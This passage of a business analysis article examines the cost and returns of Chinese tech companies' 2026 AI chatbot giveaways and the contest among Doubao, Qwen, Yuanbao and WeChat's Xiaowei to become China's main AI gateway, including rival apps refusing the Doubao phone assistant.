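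Alibaba's cost per added user also depends heavily on the choice of tracker. AICPB.com counted a gain of only 20 million daily users for Qwen, which raises the cost from 75 yuan to 250. Its data give about 33 yuan for Tencent and 20 for ByteDance, close to the results in the table. Alibaba spent the most per added user by either count.

Qwen's daily use also peaked on the second day of its campaign, before Alibaba had spent most of the money. Users had placed roughly 36 million orders by then. At 25 yuan each, those would have cost about 900 million yuan, or 14 yuan per added daily user. The money Alibaba spent after the peak may still have brought in new people, since over 130 million had shopped through Qwen by 17 February. Arguably, Alibaba was paying for people to try AI shopping, and 5 billion yuan divided by 130 million people is about 38 yuan each.

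Baidu's separate Ernie app gained about 200,000 daily users, so 500 million yuan works out at about 2,500 yuan per added daily user. That figure is misleading because most of Baidu's effort went into the assistant inside its search app.

### Why a free user costs more in AI

Internet companies have long given services away and earned the money back from advertising. This works when serving one more person costs almost nothing. Once someone has uploaded a video to Douyin, ByteDance can show the same file to a million people. But people ask a chatbot different questions, so it has to produce most of its answers from scratch, and each answer takes computing power. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026) makes this argument and adds that AI apps lack a comparable network effect to offset the cost. Each new user of WeChat's payment service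 gave other people one more person to pay, but a new Doubao user does little for existing users.

The real cost of an answer is unknown, but suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.005 yuan and that the average daily user asks for ten answers a day. Each user would then cost ByteDance 0.05 yuan a day, or about 18 yuan a year. For the 181 million people who used Doubao on 30 September, the total would be 3.3 billion yuan a year. That is more than twice the estimated value of the gala prizes, which ByteDance paid for only once.

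Keeping users is expensive too. Alibaba spent up to 25 yuan on a person who took a free tea and never came back, but it keeps paying for someone who stayed and uses Qwen every day. Rao (2026), in *Cloud Profits Double, Ten Billion Yuan for Qwen*, points out that costs rise with how often people use an AI app and how complex their requests are, so more users do not necessarily bring more profit.

AI agents use especially large numbers of tokens because they carry out many steps for a single request. Tencent reported in its third-quarter results that the more than 10 million daily users of its office agent, WorkBuddy, used over 100 trillion tokens a day, or around 10 million per person. On New Year's Eve, Doubao's users averaged about 13 interactions each, or 13,000 tokens if each interaction took 1,000. The difference is still very large even though an agent probably rereads much of the same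 material at every step, which is cheaper than processing new text.

*Better Models Aren't Enough* (Lucia, 2026) reports an estimate by Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, that Chinese companies charge other businesses about 10 to 20 per cent of what international competitors charge to use their models. The low prices attract customers but reduce the income from each request. Xiong's colleague Kenneth Fong said advertising income is also limited, because the time people spend on their phones is no longer growing much. If so, some of the time people spend on Doubao may be time they would otherwise have spent on Douyin, where ByteDance already sells advertising.

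### What the AI products cost Tencent

Tencent gives the clearest account of these costs because it reports its operating profit with and without its new AI products. Its adjusted operating profit, which excludes items such as staff pay in shares, was 75.6 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, when the giveaway took place. Without the new products, it would have been 84.4 billion yuan.

The table gives both versions in billions of yuan. The first three rows come from Tencent's first-quarter slides, and the last comes from its third-quarter results. The second-quarter figure without AI is approximate because it had to be calculated from a rounded percentage change in Tencent's later filing.

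| Quarter | Profit without new AI products | Actual profit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 71.9 | 69.3 | 2.6 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 76.5 | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 8.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 86 | 75.6 | About 10 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 83.3 | 68.1 | 15.2 |

The 8.8 billion yuan difference covers five products, so it doesn't measure the cost of the holiday contest. The products are Yuanbao, the Hy family of models (also called Hunyuan), the coding tool CodeBuddy, WorkBuddy and the computer-operating agent QClaw. The difference was already 7 billion yuan in the quarter before the giveaway, and it grew by 1.8 billion in the quarter of the giveaway. If Tencent counted all 1 billion yuan of red packets in that second quarter, they account for a little over half of the increase.

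The cost kept rising after the red packets ended and Yuanbao had lost most of its new users. Tencent attributed higher spending in the third quarter to upgrading its models, building AI into WeChat and promoting AI products such as WorkBuddy. Profit fell 6 per cent from a year earlier, but would have risen 8 per cent without the new AI products. The difference between profit with and without those products grew by half in three months. By then Xiaowei, the assistant inside WeChat, had replaced QClaw on the list of new products, so the quarters are not perfectly comparable, but that change is unlikely to explain the increase.

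These sums don't include everything Tencent spent on equipment, because companies charge the cost of a computer against profit over several years. Tencent's capital expenditure, which covers computers and data centres, was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter. The company went from having 58 billion yuan more cash than debt at the end of June to having 14 billion yuan more debt than cash three months later. Much of the equipment also serves cloud customers and Tencent's other businesses, so the spending can't be attributed to Yuanbao alone.

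### Alibaba's larger losses

The holiday's cost is harder to see in Alibaba's accounts because the company was also fighting a food-delivery war. It spent 53.4 billion yuan on sales and marketing in the March quarter, or 21.9 per cent of revenue, up from 15.3 per cent a year earlier. The research firm Zacks attributed the increase to rapid delivery and winning users for Qwen. If all the vouchers were counted as sales and marketing, even 5 billion yuan of them would be about 9 per cent of that spending.

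Alibaba also named user acquisition for Qwen, rapid delivery and cloud computing as the main reasons for a free cash outflow of 17.3 billion yuan that quarter, compared with an inflow of 3.7 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow is the money left from running the business after paying for equipment. According to VectorShift's summary of the company's results call, the segment that then included Qwen lost 21.2 billion yuan because of spending on the app and on AI models.

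Starting in the June quarter, Alibaba reported its model laboratories, the Qwen consumer business and the office agent QwenWork together as "AI Labs and Applications". This segment lost 13.9 billion yuan in the June quarter and 10.5 billion in the September quarter, according to Rao. The old segment included unrelated businesses, so the smaller losses do not mean that Alibaba had halved its costs since the holiday. The new segment's September-quarter loss was about three times that of a year earlier.

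Alibaba attributed the larger loss partly to the Qwen app's inference costs, the costs of running a trained model to answer people's requests. The app was still expensive to run, even though it had far fewer daily users than in February. Alibaba has not published Qwen's share of the loss, and developing models may well account for most of it.

Alibaba's cloud business made a profit of 8.8 billion yuan in the September quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier and enough to cover most of the losses from the AI apps and laboratories. Cloud customers pay for the computing they use, so more use raises revenue as well as costs.

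Alibaba spent 35 billion yuan on the food-delivery war in the third quarter of 2025, according to Ifeng Tech's *Alibaba Puts Food Delivery Behind It and Pours Money into AI* (2026). Morgan Stanley's estimate for the holiday vouchers is a seventh of that, so Alibaba could easily afford the campaign, whatever it got in return.

### Looking for customers who pay

ByteDance introduced a paid version of Doubao in June 2026. In August Alibaba reported that the Qwen app had also started offering subscriptions, aimed at productivity and professional work. Subscriptions can cover the cost of serving heavy users, but Chinese consumers had many free chatbots available, and the companies had just spent billions of yuan getting them used to free services.

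ByteDance is privately held and does not publish accounts like Tencent's or Alibaba's. The best-known figure for its AI income, about $4 billion a year, comes from a South China Morning Post report. *ByteDance tops China's AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the figure as the largest amount any Chinese company had publicly claimed. Levi Li (2026), in *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao ...*, calls it an annualised run rate for the company's large-model business. A run rate projects recent income over a whole year, so about $333 million in one month would be enough to report $4 billion.

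This revenue cannot all be attributed to Doubao's users, because ByteDance also sells its models to businesses through Volcano Engine. It is unclear how much came from the app, and revenue alone does not show whether ByteDance made a profit.

The $4 billion figure may not be a record either. Alibaba's cloud business took in 17.9 billion yuan from AI-related products in the September quarter, an annual rate of about $10.7 billion. Alibaba probably counts more kinds of products, such as renting out computers for AI work, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

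By the summer, the companies were focusing more on office users. An agent that prepares reports can save staff time, so an employer has a clearer reason to pay for AI than someone writing a New Year greeting. ByteDance put the team behind its workplace app Lark, known as Feishu in China, under the head of Doubao, and moved Lark's sales staff to Volcano Engine. On 25 August it launched Doubao Work, an agent that can divide a task into parts and, with permission, operate software on the user's computer. Yicai Global reported that Alibaba had combined three tools into one office product and that Tencent had moved QClaw into the same team as WorkBuddy.

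Doubao Work quickly attracted paying customers. ByteDance announced that business customers were already bringing in more than 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue, the amount current subscriptions would generate over a year (Li Yutong, 2026, *Doubao Work Passes 8 Million Daily Users in Three Months*). That is more than the estimated value of all the gala prizes, but ByteDance had not yet collected a year's payments and also has to pay for the computing these customers use.

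Office AI may be a harder business in China than in the United States. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the business AI company AInnovation, told Yicai Global that Chinese companies are not used to paying for software subscriptions. They buy technology to cut costs, so an agent has to fit closely into how a particular business works. That requires industry knowledge, strong security and a lot of customisation, which an AI company doesn't get from having a popular chatbot.

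### Were early users worth a loss?

People who defend the spending usually compare it with earlier subsidy wars. George Chen, a technology analyst at the Asia Group in Hong Kong, told NPR that competition between Alibaba's and Tencent's payment apps a decade ago helped China's e-commerce grow so quickly, and that "history is repeating." In this view, the companies lose money while people form a habit, then earn it back once the habit is common.

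The comparison holds best for the industry as a whole. Even people who tried Qwen for a free tea and left learned that a chatbot could place an order, and they might later use another company's agent. A competitor could then benefit from Alibaba's spending. Payment services also become more useful as more people use them, and each transaction costs little, so the companies had better reason to expect a profit from payments than they have from free chatbots.

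In August, Alibaba's management reported that 250 million people had tried AI shopping for the first time through Qwen since the app's launch, up from over 130 million by 17 February. If both figures count the same thing, nearly half of these people first tried it after that date, many of them after the vouchers ended. But the 250 million is a running total, which can only rise, and Rao notes that it does not show how well the shopping worked or how much people bought.

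Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, claimed in May that the company's AI and consumer spending was producing "tangible business results", according to Barchart's *Alibaba Group Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. The results quoted there mainly concern cloud computing, where revenue from outside customers had grown by 40 per cent. They are a good reason to invest in AI, but a weaker reason to spend on consumer giveaways such as milk tea.

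Alibaba spent about 230 yuan for each user Qwen kept. At a hypothetical profit of 1 yuan per order, each of them would have to place 230 orders that they would not otherwise have placed on Taobao or another Alibaba service to cover that, before counting the cost of computing. Alibaba could also earn money from subscriptions or advertising, or save some if answers become cheaper to produce, so the vouchers may still pay for themselves over several years. The company did not expect quick returns from its AI spending as a whole. Wu told analysts in November that Alibaba expected its cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, and its finance chief, Xu Hong, promised to invest "prudently", according to Yicai.

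ByteDance has the best chance of a return because it kept the largest audience and now has something to sell to it. Some people who use Doubao at home may recommend Doubao Work to their employers. But Tencent's WorkBuddy gained more daily users than Doubao Work even though Yuanbao had lost most of its holiday audience, so a popular consumer chatbot is evidently not essential for selling office AI. ByteDance could help settle whether Doubao leads to sales of Doubao Work by publishing how many of the latter's paying customers had used Doubao first.

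## Did the contest decide which app becomes China's "AI gateway"?

The holiday contest did little to decide which app would become China's AI gateway. By December 2026, there was still no single AI app through which people started most of what they did online. Doubao had by far the most users, but in October the developers of 155 apps, including WeChat, Taobao and Alipay, refused to let ByteDance's phone assistant operate their apps. WeChat's own assistant, which Tencent began testing only in June, already had 30 million daily users.

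### Why companies want to own the first question

One reason to own an AI gateway is to influence what people buy. Someone who wants a new phone now opens Taobao and chooses from its recommendations. In *Doubao Wants to Control Phones*, Fu Xiaoyin (2026) imagines the same person asking Doubao to find the best-value phone. Doubao searches the shops, compares prices and suggests a few options. Taobao may still make the sale, but ByteDance's assistant has chosen which phones the buyer sees.

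ByteDance could then earn money from that choice by taking a commission, charging sellers for a place on the shortlist, or sending buyers to its own shops on Douyin. Taobao would probably lose advertising income, because sellers pay to appear where people are looking. Baidu built its business in much the same way when people began with a web search.

Kyle Chan, who follows Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told NPR that Alibaba wants Qwen to be the new everything app. In his account, the AI model becomes the starting point for whatever else people do online, and for some of what they do offline. According to Dao Insights, Tencent worries that people will start in a rival's assistant instead of in Tencent's own social apps.

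The argument holds only if people begin with the AI, accept its suggestions and let it finish the job, and if the shops cooperate. Walmart's trial with ChatGPT suggests that some of these conditions can be met without the others. Shoppers were much less likely to complete a purchase inside the chatbot than on Walmart's own site, but according to KrASIA, ChatGPT was roughly twice as good as search engines at finding Walmart new customers. Walmart responded by starting to put its own shopping chatbot, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. An AI may well influence where people shop even if they don't buy through it, and a large shop can try to keep control of the sale.

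### Shopping, video and messaging

Alibaba's advantage was that Qwen could carry a request through to delivery using the group's own services, without another internet company's permission. But Alibaba lacked a reason for people to open Qwen every day. The average user opened it on only five or six days in September, and people are unlikely to begin most of their tasks in an app they use that rarely.

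Ifeng Tech points out that ByteDance has records of what people watch, follow and buy on Douyin, what they ask Doubao, and what they are working on in the office app Feishu. An assistant that can read all three could know a lot about its user. But most people's messages are in WeChat, and the main payment accounts are with Tencent and an Alibaba affiliate.

People's friends are already on Tencent's WeChat, which also has mini-programs, small apps that run inside it and let people order food, hail taxis or book flights. Thorbecke (2026) argued in *Can WeChat become China's killer AI app?* that this could make WeChat the ideal place to launch agents. Tencent spent its holiday promotion money on Yuanbao, a separate app, but then also built an agent into WeChat.

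### Is a chatbot like a payment account?

Tencent hoped to repeat with Yuanbao the success that red packets had brought WeChat's payment service. Linking a bank card to WeChat in 2015 was tedious, and people who had done it would not want to do it again for another service. Their friends could now send them money through WeChat and expected to be able to get some back the same way. As more shops accepted the service, leaving became more inconvenient.

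A chatbot user has none of these ties. During Tencent's giveaway, Sun argued that red packets had once got people to link a card and friendships had then kept them on the app, but that AI users would move to whichever model was smarter. Li Hao, the delivery driver who took a free tea from Qwen, went back to Doubao.

People don't have to choose just one app. QuestMobile's September counts for Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek add up to 700 million monthly users, but it found only 546 million people using AI-native apps of any kind. The extra 154 million must be repeat counts of people who use more than one of the three. There must be at least 77 million such people, or one in seven users of AI-native apps. That minimum assumes they all use all three apps, so the true number is probably higher.

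The payment war also gives reason to doubt that one app will become the only gateway. Two years after Tencent introduced red packets, its payment service had about as many users as Alipay, which was a remarkable result, but it had not displaced Alipay.

Agents could become harder to leave than chatbots, because they need to know more about the person they work for. CFi's *ByteDance's Xiaodou Begins Public Testing* (2026) summarises brokers' research arguing that the more a personal assistant remembers, the harder it is for a user to switch. People's choice of agent could also depend on their friends again. TechNode's *WeChat is testing an "AI social" feature* (2026) describes a limited trial in which one user's assistant can contact a friend's assistant. If two assistants could settle a time for dinner, each would be more useful to people whose friends had the same one. That would be much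 closer to the payment case than anything the companies were giving away money to promote in February.

### Fewer people begin with Baidu

If people now turn to AI apps first, older gateways should be losing users. One of them, Baidu's search app, lost 15 per cent of its monthly users in the year to September 2026, and Baidu's advertising revenue also fell. This fits the idea that a gateway is valuable and that its owner can lose it.

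It doesn't show where the users went. Some presumably took their questions to Doubao or DeepSeek, but people can also search inside Douyin, WeChat and Xiaohongshu, a social network where many look for recommendations. Baidu's app still had more monthly users than Doubao, though the two counts come from different sources.

Answering questions is also easier than acting for the user, because an AI can usually do it without another company's cooperation. Sending a WeChat message or ordering from Taobao depends on the companies that own those apps, as ByteDance discovered when it let Doubao operate a phone.

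### A phone that operates other companies' apps

In December 2025 ByteDance and the phone maker Nubia released a test model, the M153, with a Doubao assistant that could operate apps for the user. All 30,000 phones sold out in a day. The assistant read the screen, worked out what the text and buttons meant, and simulated taps and swipes. If someone asked for the cheapest price on a pair of shoes, it would open Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo in turn, compare prices, collect coupons and put the cheapest pair in the basket, leaving the user to pay. It didn't need the apps' cooperation because it had deep access to the operating system, according to Huxiu's *The Doubao Phone's Second Clash with the Super-Apps* (2026).

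Within days, WeChat was logging some of these users out, and Taobao and several banking apps were interrupting them with security checks. According to Fu, WeChat said it had taken no special action and that the phone might have set off its existing safeguards. ByteDance withdrew the assistant's WeChat functions on 3 December. Tencent's chairman, Ma Huateng, told the annual staff meeting that the company had always opposed tools that record people's screens and send the recordings to the cloud, and called them extremely unsafe.

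For its second phone, ByteDance sought app owners' permission first. LatePost's *New Doubao Phone Stocks Up by the Hundred Thousand* (2026) reported in July that the assistant would work with the biggest apps only if they provided a service for it to call. The apps' owners would then decide which data and functions to open up. On 14 September, two days before the new phone went on sale from 5,999 yuan, ByteDance published a protocol that let any developer allow or refuse automatic control of its app.

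The protocol had a 30-day notice period, during which the assistant would use other companies' apps only if those companies agreed. After that, ByteDance would gradually let it use apps whose developers had not replied, depending on how risky it judged the apps to be. Because silence would count as consent, any company with doubts had a reason to refuse.

The Paper's *155 Apps Refuse the Doubao Phone* (2026) reported that 66 of the 155 apps belonged to Tencent and its affiliates, 23 to Alibaba's group, 14 to the video company Kuaishou's group and 11 to Meituan's. Some reports from the same day give a total of 151, because ByteDance updated the list twice. The list also included Pinduoduo, Xiaohongshu, several banks, the three main telecom operators, and the AI apps Yuanbao, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. GeekPark's *The First AI Phone, Refused by Half the Internet* (2026) called this the first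 open contest over who owns the AI entry point on phones.

When National Business Daily tried the new phone on its first day, Doubao could use ByteDance's own apps but could not post, shop or order a takeaway inside WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan or Taobao. People still had to do those things by hand. *The Second Doubao Phone Has Not Solved the Old Problem* (Kai Kai, 2026), however, describes the assistant hailing a car and booking flights and hotels. Even so, people joked online that the phone was only for ByteDance's apps.

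The dispute affected few people directly. According to LatePost, the companies had prepared several hundred thousand of the new phones, so even if they sold every one, the owners would make up far less than 1 per cent of Doubao's users. The dispute matters more as a sign of how the large companies will treat a competitor's agent.

### The game that logged players out

The assistant apparently caused problems in one game even without operating it. On the evening of 24 September, owners of the new phone began reporting that Tencent's *Honor of Kings* had thrown them out because of an "abnormal device environment". One player's record showed a one-minute ban for using a third-party tool. The Doubao phone team apologised, but said that its assistant had not operated the game in any way and that Tencent had not yet given the team a clear reply, National Business Daily reported on 27 September.

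That day a journalist from the news outlet New Yellow River played the game by hand, with the phone's automatic control switched off, and received the same ban. Bai Ke (2026) concludes in *The "World's First AI Agent Phone" Can't Play Honor of Kings* that the game's anti-cheating system responds to what a phone can do rather than what anyone has done with it. Software that can read the screen and simulate taps looks much like a cheating tool, even when idle.

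An unnamed person familiar with the matter said Tencent had used the same rules for some time and had not changed them for this phone. This is believable, since the earlier test model had similar problems, but outsiders cannot check it because Tencent's customer service would not explain how the detection works. Bai Ke thinks Tencent could solve the problem in the short term by adding the phone to a list of approved models. If so, ByteDance depends on a competitor to let its phone run one of China's best-known games.

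### Security or rivalry?

The companies had reasonable grounds for refusing automatic control. *151 Apps Refuse to Connect to the Doubao Phone Assistant* (Lü, 2026) lists the risks: an agent might read private messages, send money by mistake or place an order the user didn't want, and it may be unclear who is responsible. Several banks also refused, even though they have no popular chatbots to protect.

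LatePost argues that how far AI may control a phone is a question of power among the companies involved, not a technical question or mainly a privacy one. Guo Tianxiang, a research manager at the market research firm IDC, similarly said in Jiemian News' *151 Apps Refuse the Doubao Phone Assistant* (2026) that everyone involved wants to keep the initiative.

WeChat's agreements with other phone makers support this view. In June, Chang (2026) reported in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* that Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo would support a feature that lets their assistants give WeChat instructions. On an Honor phone, the assistant works out what the user wants and passes the request to WeChat. WeChat sends the message or starts the call itself and reports the result, so the assistant never sees what is on the WeChat screen.

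This arrangement answers much of Ma's objection to screen-reading, and Tencent could in principle offer it to ByteDance. Huxiu reports that ByteDance is not among WeChat's partners and attributes this to the companies' rivalry.

Meituan also treated the two companies differently. Along with JD.com, KFC and the taxi company Didi, it was one of the first to test offering its services through WeChat's AI, but it refused the Doubao phone. Rivalry may not be the only reason. Developers can control what WeChat's AI does by building special functions for it, whereas Doubao's assistant works from whatever is on the screen.

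Apple and Google have also been moving towards relying on developers' consent. Apple's App Intents and Google's AppFunctions let developers offer particular content or actions to a phone's assistant. This weakens the gateway argument, because if a shop has to agree before an AI can place an order with it, a large shop can bargain over the commission or refuse. The AI's owner then cannot simply choose among sellers who have no alternative.

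### Xiaowei inside WeChat

Tencent confirmed in June that it was testing an assistant called Xiaowei inside WeChat. Stanciuc (2026), in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout*, reported that it took both spoken and typed requests. It could search the web, sort through chats, draft replies and use mini-programs to book a flight or order a meal. At first, some transactions took several minutes and users often had to step in, according to He Yingchen (2026) in *Tencent's WeChat Tests an AI Agent*. Alex Yao, an analyst at JPMorgan, still thought the trial was reason enough for investors to stop underestimating Tencent's AI.

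The 30 million daily users that Tencent reported in November are about as many as QuestMobile counted for Qwen at the end of September. Alibaba had spent billions of yuan on vouchers to build Qwen's audience. Tencent reached the same level in about five months by adding a feature to an app people already used all day.

The daily figure was still only about 2 per cent of WeChat's 1.4 billion users. It also includes both people who order dinner through Xiaowei and people who use it to find an old message, and only the first group is much help to a company that wants to direct people's spending.

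### Xiaodou and what ByteDance can reach

On 24 November ByteDance opened an invitation-only public test of Xiaodou, a personal assistant app, Caixin reported that day. Xiaodou keeps working in the background after the user puts the phone down. With permission, it connects to Douyin, Feishu, calendars and health apps, and it can warn of scheduling conflicts or vouchers about to expire. Meta and OpenAI had released their own personal agents, Muse and Dots, in September.

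In ByteDance's demonstration video, Xiaodou remembers when the user opened a bag of cat food, estimates how much is left and offers to order more. If the user agrees, it places the order and sets a reminder for the following month. ByteDance plans to bring these abilities into the main Doubao app, according to the Yangtse Evening Post's *Doubao's Personal Assistant Xiaodou Opens for Testing* (2026). Doubao's lead in users could help most there, because ByteDance would not need another giveaway to get people to try them.

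Ifeng Tech's reporter spent a day with Xiaodou and was impressed and irritated. In about 15 minutes, Xiaodou collected 24 Douyin videos in a Feishu table and summarised a set of research documents. But it had also sent an unprompted reminder about pictures missing from a project the reporter had already finished, because it relied on a document that nobody had updated. More personal data therefore won't necessarily make an assistant better, and users may have to keep their files up to date for it to work well.

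Some of the gaps were in ByteDance's own services, so rivals' refusals were only part of what kept the company from offering an all-purpose assistant. Xiaodou could not read the reporter's personal data in the news app Toutiao, the video editor Jianying or ByteDance's apps for novels and short dramas. Even Douyin did not supply viewing figures for the reporter's own videos.

Xiaodou also telephoned a restaurant to ask whether it took bookings for two. A synthetic voice said that the call was AI-generated and recorded, then began to check the restaurant's name, and the staff hung up. The reporter could see why a business might not want such calls. If one customer's assistant rings ten restaurants about a table, nine of them spend time on a booking they won't get.

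### What is a lead in chatbot users worth?

Doubao's lead probably matters a good deal for answering questions. ByteDance can show a new feature to more than 400 million people a month, and businesses have reason to care whether Doubao mentions them. If people ask Doubao what they used to ask Baidu, ByteDance may also be able to take some of Baidu's advertising revenue, though it would have to sell ads without making people distrust the answers.

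Doubao's lead in users helps it less when people want a task done. It had about six times as many daily users as Xiaowei, but Tencent, Alibaba and Meituan still did not let its phone assistant into their apps. The lead may even have made them warier, because a company like Taobao has more to lose by helping Doubao when more people start there.

Phone makers could also reach users before any of the three companies, since an assistant built into the phone is available before the user opens an app. Huxiu cites IDC's forecast that AI phones would make up 53 per cent of shipments in China in 2026. Phone makers also need the app owners' cooperation, but several already have Tencent's.

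If the refusals continue, the most likely result is several partial gateways. People might ask Doubao about a film, buy the ticket through Qwen and have Xiaowei tell their friends. Each company would have some influence on what people see and buy, mostly within its own services, but much less than the gateway argument implies. Doubao's lead would become more valuable if the large apps gave it access, or if its memory of people's lives made it hard to leave. Daily user counts would be little help in judging either. A more useful measure would be the number of purchases people start in one company's assistant and complete in another company's shop.
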